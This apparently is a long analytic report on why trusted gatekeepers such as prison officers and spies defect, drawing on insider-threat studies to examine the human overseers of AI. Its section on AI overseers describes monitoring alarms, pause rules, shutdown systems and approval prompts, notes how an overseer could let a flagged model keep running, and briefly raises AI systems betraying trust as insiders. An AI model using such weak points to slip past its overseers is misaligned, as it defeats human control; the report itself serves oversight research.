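# Why trusted gatekeepers defect and what that implies for human overseers of AI

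## What it means for a gatekeeper to defect

A gatekeeper is a person whose consent, inspection or inaction decides whether something under guard gets out or gets through. Prison officers, customs inspectors and keepers of classified files are gatekeepers, and so are the people who oversee artificial intelligence. Companies now let AI systems run commands and write software with little help, and somebody has to approve what those systems do, watch how they behave and be able to switch them off. Gatekeepers defect when they knowingly use a trusted position against the duty that comes with it, whether by action or inaction. Criminologists have studied such conduct among prison staff, and security specialists have studied it among spies, fraudsters and saboteurs. This report examines why trusted people turn against their duty, which of the pressures on them also affect AI overseers, and which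 protections against those pressures are supported by evidence.

Any guarding arrangement has three parties: an institution, a guard, and the person or system under guard. The institution, such as a prison service or an AI company, wants something held or checked and gives the guard part of its authority to do this. The guard usually has much closer contact with the person or system than anyone senior does. A prison officer spends whole shifts among prisoners and may go weeks without a proper conversation with the governor. The institution therefore learns what happens largely from the guard's own account, which may be a signature in a log, a ticked box, or the absence of any report.

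A guard's cooperation is valuable to whoever is behind the gate. Getting past a wall takes tools, time and luck, while a guard only has to agree or look away at the right moment, and whatever gets through then passes as approved by the institution. The institution also needs every guard to be reliable on every shift, whereas the party under guard may need only one lapse. All of this is true before anyone has tried to win the guard over, and it doesn't depend on the prisoner being cunning or the guard being wicked.

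A gatekeeper is one sort of insider, a word that security specialists define in different ways. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), includes anyone who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them, even a repair person with a badge. *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a 2025 commentary by Paul Martin and Sarah Mercer for the British defence institute RUSI, defines an insider as a person who betrays trust, which excludes honest employees. The wider sense is more useful for explaining defection, because an explanation has to say why one trusted person defects when a colleague with the same access and pay does not. An insider is therefore taken here to be a person with authorised access who could use it to harm the organisation. Most people with such access could, whether or not they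 ever do.

### Error, deception, negligence and dissent

CISA's definition of insider threat includes harm that insiders do "wittingly or unwittingly", so it covers both a spy and a clerk who mistypes an email address. Defection is much narrower, as an invented example may help to show.

Suppose an officer named Harris checks parcels in a prison storeroom. On Monday he confuses two similar names and passes a parcel he should have sent back, which is an honest error. On Tuesday he passes a parcel with a forged authorisation good enough to fool anybody. He is still loyal, but someone has deceived him. On Wednesday he is tired and stamps the last ten parcels unopened, hoping they contain nothing forbidden, which is negligence. On Thursday he dissents openly, telling the governor in writing that the parcel rules are cruel to prisoners' families and that he will not enforce them, and the governor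 gives the day's work to somebody else. By Friday Harris has changed his mind and returned to his post. A prisoner who once talked another man out of attacking him asks him to leave one parcel shut. Harris defects when he does so, without knowing what is in the parcel, and stamps it as inspected.

We can't classify these days by their results alone. A parcel that Harris should have stopped may have gone through on any of four of them, and the paperwork for Wednesday looks exactly like the paperwork for Friday. What Harris knew matters more, but knowingly breaking a rule is not enough to make him a defector. CISA describes negligent insiders as people who are generally familiar with the security rules and choose to ignore them, which fits what Harris did on Wednesday. He didn't take that day's shortcut to help anyone get around the inspection, and he would have been dismayed to hear that something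 had got in. On Friday he used his position to help the man he was supposed to be checking. He took care not to learn what the parcel held, but that is no defence, because the favour was to let it through without looking. The line between negligence and defection can blur in practice. An officer who skips the checks every Wednesday, and has begun to suspect that the prisoners plan around it, is already moving from one to the other.

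Knowledge is a better test of defection than malice, although official definitions rely heavily on malice. CISA ties intentional threats to personal benefit or a personal grievance. *Categories of Insider Threats*, from the Intelligence and National Security Alliance, an American association, classifies a person who harms information systems "through action or inaction without malicious intent" as an unintentional insider. By that wording, what Harris did in the storeroom on Friday would count as unintentional, since he bore the prison no ill will and made no money. Yet he falsified a record on purpose. People who defect out of pity, affection or principle may wish their employer no harm, so a definition that requires malice leaves out a good part of the subject.

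Open dissent, unlike defection, leaves the institution able to respond. Harris's letter on Thursday was a refusal of duty, and perhaps a sacking offence, but the governor knew about it within the hour and could put another officer in the storeroom. Nobody could respond to Harris's defection on Friday because nobody knew about it. Leakers who act from conscience do not fit easily into either category, since they may have a dissenter's reasons but still use their access in secret.

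The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. *Malicious Insider Threats*, an overview from the University of Nebraska at Omaha, recommends better training or procedures to prevent honest mistakes, and getting workers more engaged in their jobs to prevent negligence. CISA adds that organisations can reduce accidents but never wholly prevent them. *What Is Your Definition of Insider Threat*, from the security-training organisation SANS, advises treating people who make mistakes, neglect their duties or are tricked as good people who need security made simple for them. It leaves malicious insiders to what may be a separate team, whose member is "a hunter looking for evil". This division of labour is sensible, but it separates good people from evil ones. Harris was the same man from Monday to Friday, so a hunter looking for evil would have had no reason to investigate him on Thursday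 night.

Prison researchers also use the term "boundary violation" for conduct that blurs or removes the professional distance between staff and the people they supervise. A shared meal can count, as can a sexual relationship or smuggling in contraband. Some boundary violations are defections, while others are lapses of judgement by officers who mean to do their job and think they are doing it. An officer can also defect without being close to a prisoner, for example by selling a prisoner's file to a stranger. Boundary violations are relevant to defection mainly because prison research suggests that small ones can lead to serious ones.

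### Without obvious irrationality

Some gatekeepers who defect are stupid or unwell, but people can also defect without obvious irrationality. Each step can look reasonable given what they know, want and fear at the time, even if the whole course is ruinous, as when an officer loses his career, his pension and possibly his liberty over a parcel.

On Friday, Harris weighs the risk of passing a parcel that is probably harmless against losing the goodwill of a prisoner who has kept him from injury, goodwill he may need again on that wing. The next week the prisoner asks again. Harris could refuse and risk the prisoner telling somebody about the first parcel, or he could report himself and very likely lose his job. Passing one more parcel seems easier than either, and it still does the week after, when he has more to confess. He is roughly choosing between an unpleasant conversation now and a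 prison sentence in two years, but he never faces that choice directly because he decides about one parcel at a time.

Harris can miss how small risks add up if he considers each week separately. Suppose each parcel carries an independent 2 per cent chance of discovery. Every week, he can truthfully tell himself that he will almost certainly get away with this one. But the chance that he has been caught by the fiftieth parcel is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent.

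Defectors may still calculate badly. Harris cannot check his 2 per cent estimate, which may be wrong by a factor of ten. He may be frightened or short of sleep, or may have convinced himself that the parcels hold birthday cards. On that first Friday, he did not ask what a second request would do to him, as a better calculator would have. The claim is only that someone who knew what Harris knew and had the same worries could make sense of each step he took. If that is right, an employer who screens only for foolish or disturbed applicants will probably hire him. Telling him that corruption ends badly may not help much either, because he would agree but not think that it described his parcel.

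### What AI overseers do in late 2026

An AI overseer is a person who approves an AI system's actions, reviews its behaviour, or can restrict or stop it. This covers several quite different jobs, with widely varying power.

The most ordinary form of human oversight of AI is approving the actions of an agent, an AI system that carries out a task on a computer step by step. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked for the user's approval before running commands or changing files. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, this causes approval fatigue, in which people who click "approve" all day stop looking closely at what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97 per cent of the prompts. Most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, as Anthropic acknowledges. An attentive user would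 therefore also approve nearly all of them, so the figure doesn't measure how many approvals were careless. In August 2026 Anthropic made automatic checking the default on several of its subscription plans, reporting that it did at least as well as manual review on every measure the company had tested.

Human approval has become patchier as a result. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer named Kai who usually runs three or four sessions in parallel and checks on them when he needs to. But when the agent reviews colleagues' code on his behalf, he checks each review himself. An approver who approves a command without reading it is in the same position as Harris on Wednesday. He would be defecting only if he knew he should stop the command.

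Other overseers read logs and respond to alerts. At OpenAI, software does most of the reading. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers that come before any human response, from probes of a model's internal activity to automated investigation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) gives the clearest account of what the company asks of people. If the monitoring system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule guards well against defection because the teams are expected to pause if they are in doubt, and because three teams receive the page. But people still have to pause the activity, so an overseer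 who wanted the model to carry on could argue that a real alarm was false, or do nothing when the 30 minutes ran out and hope that the others did the same.

Evaluators test models before and during use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) divides this work into fixed sets of tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing, which stress-tests models for bad behaviour. An evaluator may never personally approve a model, but the colleagues who do rely on the evaluator's results. An evaluator could therefore defect just by leaving out an awkward result.

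Somebody must also decide whether a model may move to its next stage. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes three stages, each with its own safeguards: research, use inside the company and release to outsiders. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards. Such a rule would give power to the people who write and approve that documentation. Gatekeepers can also sit outside the company. Stan's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* reported in June 2026 that the Trump administration had asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with the government approving access customer by customer.

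Finally, some gatekeepers can stop a system that is already running. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the company's research workloads and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI designed it to stop the output if Control Room itself goes down, but there is no such default if the overseer fails to act. The 35 seconds begin with the decision, so an overseer who keeps putting it off can leave a model running until somebody else steps in.

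In all these jobs a human oversees the AI, and the doubt is about the human. Much writing on "AI insider risk" is instead about whether the AI can be trusted. Martin and Mercer, in their RUSI commentary, propose replacing "person" with "entity" in the definition of an insider, so that it covers an AI system that betrays its employer's trust. Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026) describes a different concern. The agency's updated guide for employers warns that staff with privileged access could poison a model's training data or alter its parameters, which would make the AI the insider's target. Both concerns are compatible with doubt about the human overseer, and an untrustworthy AI would have the most to gain from an unreliable one. But there is far more evidence about human insiders, who have left decades of court records and personnel files, while Martin and Mercer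 could point to few publicised cases of AI insiders.

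## What the records of known insiders show

Most of what researchers know about human insiders comes from collections of cases that ended in an arrest, or at least in an inquiry. Coders read court papers and press reports, and occasionally use interviews, to record each offender's apparent motives, accomplices and troubles. Much of the apparent conflict between collections comes from differences in how cases got into them and what the coders counted. In one collection, fewer than one insider in twenty showed signs of disgruntlement, while in another, more than nine in ten had had a bad experience at work before they handed over any secrets.

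### Fraudsters and saboteurs

CERT, a security group at Carnegie Mellon University, has gathered one of the largest collections of insider cases. *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2019), a set of slides from the university's Software Engineering Institute, which houses CERT, covers about 1,100 people who committed fraud, sabotage, theft of intellectual property or misuse. It includes only U.S. cases with public information and excludes any that a court dismissed or the parties settled privately. Most of the included cases went through the federal criminal courts. The figures therefore leave out cases that employers handled quietly, such as when a bank let a dishonest clerk resign.

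Most of these insiders apparently worked alone. Coders found no accomplice for 683 of them and could not tell for another 123. Some 238 (21.3 per cent of all the insiders) colluded with somebody outside the organisation and 128 (11.5 per cent) with another insider, including 67 who did both. Outsiders had recruited or induced 157 insiders (14.0 per cent), so at least 81 insiders had an outside partner but no recorded recruiter. Some of them may have done the recruiting themselves.

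The finding that one insider in seven was tempted by someone else may not hold for corrupt prison officers, because an officer who brings in contraband needs a customer, whereas an accountant can embezzle alone. Motive also varies with the type of crime. Only 51 of CERT's insiders (4.6 per cent) showed signs of being disgruntled, but 34 of those 51 had sabotaged computer systems. Disgruntlement would have looked much more important if the collection had consisted entirely of saboteurs.

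Earlier work from the same group did concentrate on sabotage. The U.S. Secret Service, which worked with CERT on research into attacks against critical infrastructure, reported that most of the saboteurs were former employees with at least some desire for revenge. *The CERT® Guide to Insider Threats* likewise describes revenge as the usual motive for insider sabotage. In *Insider Threats*, the security writer Bruce Schneier criticized a CERT study of 49 attacks between 1996 and 2002 for covering attacks on information systems but leaving out crimes that merely used them, such as embezzlement. Most of the attacks studied were therefore destructive, so revenge was bound to be the most common motive.

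### Spies

The US Defense Department founded the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC) in 1986, after the arrest of John Walker, a Navy radioman who had sold secrets for years. The centre keeps a database of Americans involved in espionage, and Herbig (2017) used it to study 209 of them in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*. Besides people convicted of espionage, she counted those who had fled, killed themselves before trial, received immunity or pleaded guilty to a lesser offence, provided that there was clear evidence of espionage or an attempt at it. Her information came largely from newspapers, books and other open sources.

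Herbig grouped the spies by when they began spying. Of the 67 who started in 1990 or later, roughly 60 per cent volunteered and 40 per cent were recruited. Foreign intelligence services recruited 16 of the 27 recruits, friends recruited eight, and family members recruited three. Someone they already knew therefore recruited about 40 per cent of them, and would have needed no pretext to approach them.

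Of the 67 spies in the recent group, 37 (55 per cent) spied at least partly for money and 30 (45 per cent) had divided loyalties, meaning allegiance to another country or cause. Herbig's summary gives lower figures, 28 and 22 per cent, because they are percentages of the 134 motives that coders recorded, about two per spy. Each motive could be recorded only once per person, so the 37 records of money represent 37 people, and the same applies to divided loyalties.

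Counting spies rather than motives also changes the trend. The proportion of spies who wanted money fell only from 60 per cent among those who began before 1980 to 55 per cent among those who began after 1989, with a peak of 78 per cent in the 1980s. Money's share of all recorded motives fell further, from 41 to 28 per cent, because recent spies have more motives on file. Coders found ingratiation, roughly the wish to please somebody or win them over, in 6 of the 68 earliest spies and 22 of the 67 most recent. They found coercion in only two of the recent group.

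Herbig also reports that 34 of the 50 spies in the recent group whose payment she could establish (68 per cent) received nothing. This does not show that most spies were indifferent to money. Of the 94 spies who went unpaid across the whole period, the authorities stopped 46, about half, before they could pass on anything to be paid for. Another 24 acted from ideology or divided loyalties and never asked for payment.

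The same database also records personal crises. In the six months before they began spying, 68 of the 209 spies (33 per cent) reportedly had trouble with debt. Twenty had marital problems, 20 had started an affair, 19 had separated or divorced, and seven had lost a relative or close friend. Some of the changes were happy, such as the 11 new engagements or marriages. Herbig describes a problem growing for months until some smaller event makes espionage look like the way out. Her example is a person going through a divorce who has been coping until one more lawyer's bill arrives.

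The idea is plausible, but the coders seldom found a trigger. They identified an immediate financial crisis in 16 cases, a personal or workplace conflict in 16, a separation in five and a threat in two, so at most 39 of the 209 spies had an identified trigger. Herbig warns that much of the information is missing, so others may have had triggers that newspapers never reported. The debt figure has a different weakness, because the database leaves out honest people with security clearances, many of whom also have trouble with debt.

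*The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019), a narrower PERSEREC study, examined what people had noticed before the arrests of 83 people convicted of taking Defense Department material without authority. All were arrested after November 1985. Two researchers coded each case separately for 392 variables, again from public sources. Money was again the most common motive, present in 40 cases, and blackmail was rare, present in five. The study's cases overlap with Herbig's, so agreement between the two is weaker confirmation than it might seem.

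Jaros and colleagues' most useful finding for an employer is that in 74 of the 83 cases, there was no evidence that the offender had chosen the job or career in order to take anything. The other nine apparently had. Most of the group were presumably honest when they were hired, and either their circumstances or they themselves changed afterward. An employer also couldn't have picked them out by age or family, because Jaros and colleagues found no demographic profile apart from the fact that 79 of them were men. The CERT guide reaches the same conclusion about malicious insiders generally.

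Whitty (2018), in *Developing a conceptual model for insider threat*, studied 99 insider attacks in the UK by interviewing investigators, managers, security staff and colleagues who had known the insider. The interviews gave her details that would not interest a court. She describes a wider range of people than the usual disgruntled employee, including "the show off", "the addict" and "the career criminal", and concludes that people reach an attack by several different routes. However, colleagues who know about the attack may remember the insider as more sinister than he or she seemed at the time.

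### How many prison staff defect

None of these studies can show how common defection is, because they count offenders but not the honest people around them. Prison services can estimate it a little better, since they know how many staff they employ.

The best-known British figure is now twenty years old and of historical interest only. In a confidential report obtained by the press in 2006, the Metropolitan Police and the Prison Service's anti-corruption unit estimated that at least 1,000 staff in the prisons of England and Wales were corrupt, about 2 per cent of the service's staff of just under 50,000 at the time. Nobody had proved a thousand cases, and an estimate based on suspicion can be too high or too low.

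Official counts of investigations are much lower. The authorities in England and Wales recorded 43 investigations of prison staff for inappropriate relationships in 2019/20 and 49 in 2023/24. Publicly run prisons there have more than 20,000 officers, so the 2023/24 investigations involved fewer than one officer in 400, even if each concerned a different officer.

The difference between the two figures doesn't show that prisons have become more honest. The police estimate covered every kind of corruption and tried to include staff who hadn't been caught. The later figures cover one kind of misconduct, and only cases where someone was suspicious enough to open an investigation. They also include any staff the investigations cleared and miss relationships that nobody noticed, so the count could be too high or too low.

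The rise from 43 to 49 also means little. If investigations occur independently at a constant underlying rate, two yearly counts of this size will differ by six or more over half the time. Even a real increase could have a good cause, such as colleagues becoming more willing to report. The numbers support only the conclusion that detected relationships involve a small fraction of staff in any year. The proportion of officers who defect at some point in their careers must be higher than the proportion who do so in one year, but these counts are not enough to calculate it.

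### The critical pathway, stage by stage

The most influential attempt to explain such cases is the critical pathway, which Shaw and Sellers set out in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, published in the CIA's journal in 2015. They describe a person who brings certain predispositions to a job, comes under stress, behaves in ways that worry other people, and meets a poor response from the organisation. A hostile act becomes more likely as these factors accumulate. Good management or other helpful circumstances can still take somebody off the path, and very few employees go through all of it.

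Predispositions include psychiatric and medical disorders that affect judgement, a difficult personality, a history of breaking rules, and connections with people who might want to harm the employer. Shaw and Sellers also include unusual travel. Their most striking evidence is a study of 24 convicted American spies, 20 of whom had difficulties with alcohol. However, nine of the 24 said they drank more while they were spying, so the spying may well have contributed to the drinking. On rule-breaking, Shaw and Sellers cite a study of computer saboteurs in which 30 per cent had significant earlier violations, including arrests, and the other 70 per cent presumably had none on record.

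The next stage is stress, which may be personal, professional or financial. Shaw and Sellers describe Thomas Dolce, a civilian employee of the US Army convicted of espionage. His mother died suddenly, his wife developed cancer about a year later, and most of his spying took place in the three years before her death. For stress at work, they rely on an unpublished manuscript from 2010, according to which 78 per cent of insiders had experienced at least one negative event at work before they first communicated with a foreign government, and 92 per cent had before they gave it protected information.

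These percentages are high partly because the category includes poor performance reviews, stressful working environments and trouble with other people, and few employees avoid all of these for long. Spies usually make contact before they hand anything over, so the 92 per cent figure covers a longer stretch of their careers than the 78 per cent figure. It could be higher for that reason alone, even if pressure wasn't mounting.

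Worrying behaviour comes next. Shaw and Sellers cite research in which 80 per cent of offenders had already come to their organisation's attention, for reasons including lateness, truancy, arguments with colleagues and security violations. In 31 per cent of the attacks studied at financial companies, other people had specific information about the insider's plans or activities. Jaros and colleagues found that somebody had noticed worrying behaviour or a change in behaviour before the arrest in 32 of their 83 Defense Department cases, or 39 per cent, and that somebody reported it in 23 of the 32. Their figure is lower than the 80 per cent Shaw and Sellers cite, but they counted only signs that had caused concern, which is a stricter test than counting any lateness.

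The organisation then makes things worse by ignoring the problem, investigating it clumsily or dismissing the person without thinking about what he might do next. One chief information officer had lost his job for spying on executives' messages. Years later he hacked the company, and blamed the rude and humiliating way its security staff had treated him. Shaw and Sellers report that dismissed employees carried out over 80 per cent of sabotage incidents against critical infrastructure systems. That is a good reason to handle dismissals carefully and cancel passwords promptly. But this evidence is less relevant to gatekeepers than the rest, because a gatekeeper who loses his job also loses the authority that made him worth corrupting.

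Shaw and Sellers show that the whole sequence fits three well-known Americans: the revolutionary general Benedict Arnold, the army leaker Chelsea Manning, and Aaron Alexis, who shot dead twelve people at the Washington Navy Yard in 2013. All three had troubled histories and superiors who missed or underestimated the danger. These cases illustrate the model clearly but are a weak test of it, because a biographer studying a long, well-documented life can usually find some predisposition, some stress and some manager who should have paid more attention.

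The order of events is less certain than the name "pathway" implies. Shaw and Sellers, again citing the unpublished manuscript, say that the factors seem to accumulate in roughly the order given, but they later offer that order as a hypothesis for researchers to test. A bad employer can do harm at any point. If management humiliates a contented officer in his first month, the poor response comes first and may cause the worrying behaviour.

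The list of factors has also grown. In a later account, Shaw adds organisational stress, such as mergers and redundancies, and stress that affects a whole community, such as the pandemic. He also adds immaturity to the predispositions and warns that an employee in therapy may still be a risk. Many of the changes came from more than 2,000 security practitioners who had trained in the model, and he presents them as useful hypotheses. They may well help a manager who is worried about somebody, but each new category makes it easier to place a known offender on the pathway. Community stress, for example, applied to practically every employee in the world during the pandemic.

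### How 4.6 per cent can sit beside 92 per cent

CERT counted signs of disgruntlement, while the study of spies counted bad events at work. A person can have a bad performance review without becoming disgruntled, and can be disgruntled without anybody writing it down. Two other figures fall between them:

| Figure | Whose cases | What the coders counted |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6% | About 1,100 fraudsters, saboteurs, thieves and misusers (Software Engineering Institute) | Signs of disgruntlement |
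| 24% | 83 people who took Defense Department material (Jaros and colleagues) | An event at work that contributed to the decision |
| 30% | 67 people who began espionage-related crimes after 1989 (Herbig) | Disgruntlement as any of the person's motives |
| 78% and 92% | Insiders who dealt with a foreign government (cited by Shaw and Sellers) | Any negative event at work before contact, or before handing over information |

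First, the offences differ in how far money explains them. Someone who files false expense claims gets money however he feels about his employer, so a prosecutor has little reason to ask about his feelings. Sabotage rarely earns the saboteur any money, so a court will want to know why he did it.

Coding rules can also change the counts substantially. Jaros and colleagues counted divided loyalties in only 9 of 83 cases, while Herbig's figures imply 30 of 67. The counts differ because Herbig's category includes loyalty to causes and ideologies as well as countries, whereas Jaros and colleagues counted ideology separately and found another 25 people there.

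The results also depend on how detailed the sources are. A press report may describe a clerk's theft of $40,000 but leave out his quarrels with his manager, and coders who treat that omission as a "no" will record him as not disgruntled. Jaros and colleagues used a similar rule for children. They recorded "No Children" when public sources gave no sign of any, and 58 of their 83 offenders were recorded as childless. They disclosed the rule, and nothing important depends on it, but a disgruntlement figure based on the same rule would be a minimum.

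The findings on alcohol give some idea of how much a study's depth can matter. Of the 24 convicted spies, 20 had difficulties with drink. Jaros and colleagues found behaviour that matched the government's security concerns about alcohol in only 12 of their 83 cases, or 14 per cent. The 24 may have been unusually heavy drinkers, and the two studies used different standards. But someone had evidently asked the 24 about their habits, since 16 reported a family history of alcoholism, a detail newspapers don't often print.

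Neither headline figure is a reliable estimate of the share of insiders with a grievance. CERT's figure probably misses many people who kept their resentment to themselves or whose resentment never came up in court. The 92 per cent surely includes many people whose bad review had nothing to do with their crime. The 24 per cent from Jaros and colleagues is the most relevant to why people defect, because they asked whether the event contributed to the decision, but they had to judge this from public accounts written after the arrest.

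### Are defectors normal people?

Shaw and Sellers begin their account of predispositions by stating, "Normal and well-adjusted people do not commit hostile insider acts." If that is true, an employer mainly needs to find the abnormal and badly adjusted people and look after them or keep them out. Harris, the officer with the unopened parcel, would also be very unlikely to defect.

Some of the evidence supports the claim that all insider offenders are maladjusted. Drinking among the 24 spies was well above normal, and Whitty's cases included addicts and career criminals. But Jaros and colleagues found psychological conditions of concern to security officials in only 18 of 83 cases, and a claim about all offenders needs evidence about nearly all of them. Thin files could explain part of the low count, but they don't show that the other 65 people were maladjusted.

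The claim also risks being true by definition. The predispositions Shaw and Sellers list include foreign travel and a relative with a criminal record, neither of which makes a person badly adjusted. A definition of "abnormal" broad enough to cover every known offender would also cover much of the honest workforce. About one American in ten has a personality disorder, and hardly any of them betray their employers. Shaw and Sellers accept that only a small minority of people with their listed predispositions ever do anything hostile.

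A rival model, MAP-IT (Multiple Approach Paths to Insider Threat), starts from ordinary psychology. It appeared in 2022 and covers intentional, ambivalent and unintentional insiders. In this model, people notice when their attitudes or conduct differ from those of a group, and they have normal ways of coping with the discrepancy. For example, a new officer who believes in searching every bag might join a team that lets its friends through unsearched. He can argue with them or put up with feeling like an outsider. He can also decide that the rule was silly in the first place, which is comfortable and doesn't require any disorder.

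MAP-IT fits the 74 people who apparently joined the Defense Department without any plan to take things from it. It also allows for someone who is half loyal and half not, which seems true to life. But nearly everybody has felt out of step with a group and found ways to cope, so the model doesn't easily explain why so few of them defect. The critical pathway can explain this, since few people suffer all of its misfortunes at once, but it doesn't easily explain offenders who seemed perfectly well. Ruohonen and Saddiqa's (2024) review, *What Do We Know About the Psychology of Insider Threats*, found many distinct theories but still no robust psychological one.

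To settle the matter, we would need to compare offenders with honest colleagues who held similar jobs. Suppose that 92 per cent of spies and 90 per cent of their loyal colleagues had a bad experience at work over the same number of years. Such an experience would then barely help distinguish spies from loyal staff. If only 30 per cent of the loyal colleagues had one, it would be about three times as common among spies and worth an employer's attention. Shaw and Sellers give no figure for loyal staff, so their 92 per cent is consistent with either case.

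The pathway's developers have since made such a comparison in a small pilot study. Average risk scores were 14.8 for employees in good standing, 27.0 for people referred for investigation and 51.7 for known offenders. This pattern is encouraging for the model, but investigators dig far more deeply into a spy's life than into a reliable clerk's, and a longer file offers more items to score. A scorer who knows that someone was a spy may also mistake ordinary difficulties for warning signs. A fairer test would score people before anyone knew what they were going to do, then compare the scores with what they later did.

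Shaw and Sellers's claim may still be partly true because it includes the word "hostile." Few people would call Aaron Alexis well adjusted, and a rule derived from mass shootings and long espionage careers might hold for those cases. But gatekeepers often defect in much less dramatic ways, and Harris did so without any hostility. Personal trouble probably raises the risk of defection, but the evidence doesn't justify assuming that an officer without visible trouble is safe.

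### What the files leave out

These collections include only offenders who were found out, and how they were found out affects what the files contain. Tips made up 22 per cent of the known methods of detection for Herbig's recent spies, and surveillance 36 per cent. A spy who worries his colleagues is more likely to prompt a tip than one who is pleasant and punctual. Researchers therefore find that colleagues often noticed something beforehand partly because offenders who were noticed were more likely to be caught and studied.

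Volunteers may be over-represented for a similar reason. They have commonly begun by offering secrets to a foreign embassy, and the FBI is widely reported to watch the entrances of the most likely ones. Undercover agents, or people working with them, were in contact with 28 of the 83 offenders in the Defense Department study at some point. Someone recruited by an old friend doesn't need to go near an embassy or respond to a stranger's approach. The true proportion of recruits could easily be higher than 40 per cent, but we can't say how much higher.

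The records also leave out spies who have not yet been caught, which can make recent spies' careers look shorter than they are. Herbig found that 37 per cent of spies who began before 1980 lasted five years or more, against only 18 per cent of those who began after 1989, and she calls this heartening for counterespionage. She may be right, but somebody who began in 2012 and was still undetected in 2015, when her data ended, could not appear in the table. The FBI arrested Ben-Ami Kadish in 2008 for passing documents to Israel between 1979 and 1985, and in 1990 he would have counted as a loyal engineer about to retire. If similar cases from the recent group come to light, the share of that group known to have lasted five years or more will rise.

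Prosecutors' choices affect the collections as well. Nearly all of the earlier spies passed government secrets to foreign powers, but only 78 per cent of the recent group did. The rest leaked to journalists, broke export rules, stole trade secrets or acted as unregistered foreign agents. Herbig thinks this wider range of offences partly explains why divided loyalties have become more common. A change in the law or in an attorney general's priorities can therefore be mistaken for a change in insiders' motives.

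Motives are uncertain even when the record is detailed. Herbig notes that spies tend to justify themselves once caught, and that for some this later account is the only evidence of motive. Gregg Bergersen, a Pentagon analyst whom a friend paid for documents, denied at trial that he had done it for the money and blamed drink and gambling. Perhaps he was partly right, but a defendant has good reason to blame an illness rather than greed. The prosecution also had good reason to favor greed as the explanation, because it had a video of cash going into a shirt pocket.

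For gatekeepers, the most serious gap in these records is failures to act. The coders in these studies mostly looked at people who did something, such as copying a file, moving money or wrecking a server. A skipped inspection or a missed deadline may leave no trace, and if anyone does discover it, the employer may well treat it as carelessness. Harris could have done the same favour every Friday for a year without appearing in any database.

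## How dependence and small favours compromise a guard

Gresham Sykes (1956), an American sociologist, studied guards at a maximum-security state prison in New Jersey with about 1,100 inmates. There he could observe lapses that court files seldom mention, such as skipped inspections, and ask why they happened. He found that guards often failed to report rule-breaking, gave prisoners forbidden information, neglected basic security and joined in when prisoners criticised senior officers. Few seemed to have taken bribes. Sykes thought bribery was usually unnecessary because subtler pressures had already worn away the guards' authority. His article appeared in Spanish as *La corrupción de la autoridad y la rehabilitación*, and he made the same argument in his 1958 book *The Society of Captives*.

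### Why guards tolerate minor breaches

Sykes saw sense in petty prison rules. An unpaid gambling debt can end in a stabbing, and a prisoner can trade stolen food for a weapon. But most petty offences lead to nothing worse, so a guard who treats each one as the start of a riot will nearly always be wrong. Guards also find it hard to stay ready for a crisis that rarely comes.

A guard who tries to enforce every rule can't rely on force, since he is one man among hundreds, and if he keeps calling for help he becomes a nuisance to an administration that is always short of staff. Punishment doesn't help him much more. The prisoners have already lost nearly everything that society lets a prison take away, so he can only stop their recreation, put them in solitary confinement or cancel the time off they have earned for good behaviour. If he does this constantly, he again becomes a burden to his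 superiors, who know that their control depends partly on prisoners' willingness to cooperate.

A guard's superiors judge him partly by the state of his block. If it is noisy, dirty and unruly, they conclude that he can't handle prisoners, and they remember this when they decide on raises and promotions. He therefore needs the prisoners' cooperation and has to give them something in return. He has few rewards to offer, and one of the best is to overlook minor rule-breaking or keep away from places where he would discover it.

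A guard may also be thinking of his own safety. Prisoners sometimes take hostages in a riot, and his life could then depend on how they remember him. Guards rarely mentioned this fear to Sykes, but their wives spoke about it much more openly. Harris, the officer who passed an unopened parcel for a prisoner who had once protected him, was likewise keeping the goodwill of someone who might protect him again.

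Sykes calls this exchange corruption through reciprocity, and he describes two other ways for a guard to lose authority. The first is friendship. The guard spends his shift among the prisoners, with no office to retreat to and no subordinate to give unpopular orders for him, and they mock him if he is cold. He may agree with them about his superiors, who reprimand him and send him orders he can't understand. Some prisoners, such as a bookmaker or a man convicted of deserting his wife, don't seem like criminals to him. The second is default, in which the guard gradually hands over his work to prisoners. A prisoner he trusts offers to lock a door, write a report or check the cells during a count, and the guard agrees out of laziness or naivety. Each task is harmless enough, but after a year or two the prisoners may be running much of the block.

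In this account, nobody sets out to betray the prison. The guard's superiors get the quiet block they wanted, and it would probably be less quiet if he followed every rule. His first breaches can therefore help him do his job well, which makes it hard for him or anyone watching to tell when his breaches no longer do.

Sykes had studied only one prison and admitted that he didn't know how widespread the problem was. Later researchers disagreed about whether his conclusions applied elsewhere. According to Glaser and Fry (1987), Lombardo challenged them in the 1980s with data from Auburn prison in New York, while Hewitt, Poole and Regoli confirmed them in a survey of a federal prison at Fort Worth. Glaser and Fry thought Lombardo's statistics were inappropriate for the purpose, and their own research in three California prisons supported Sykes's claims about reciprocity and default. The pattern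 evidently extends beyond New Jersey, although all these studies are American and decades old.

### Discretion and the boundary seesaw

No prison could function if its officers enforced every rule, so they have to use discretion. McCarthy (1984), in *Keeping an Eye on the Keeper*, defines corruption as the misuse of that discretion and divides it into misfeasance, malfeasance and nonfeasance. In the usual legal sense, misfeasance is doing a permitted thing improperly, such as giving a friend the best job in the workshop. Malfeasance is doing something the officer has no right to do, such as bringing in contraband, and nonfeasance is failing to do something he should, such as searching a cell.

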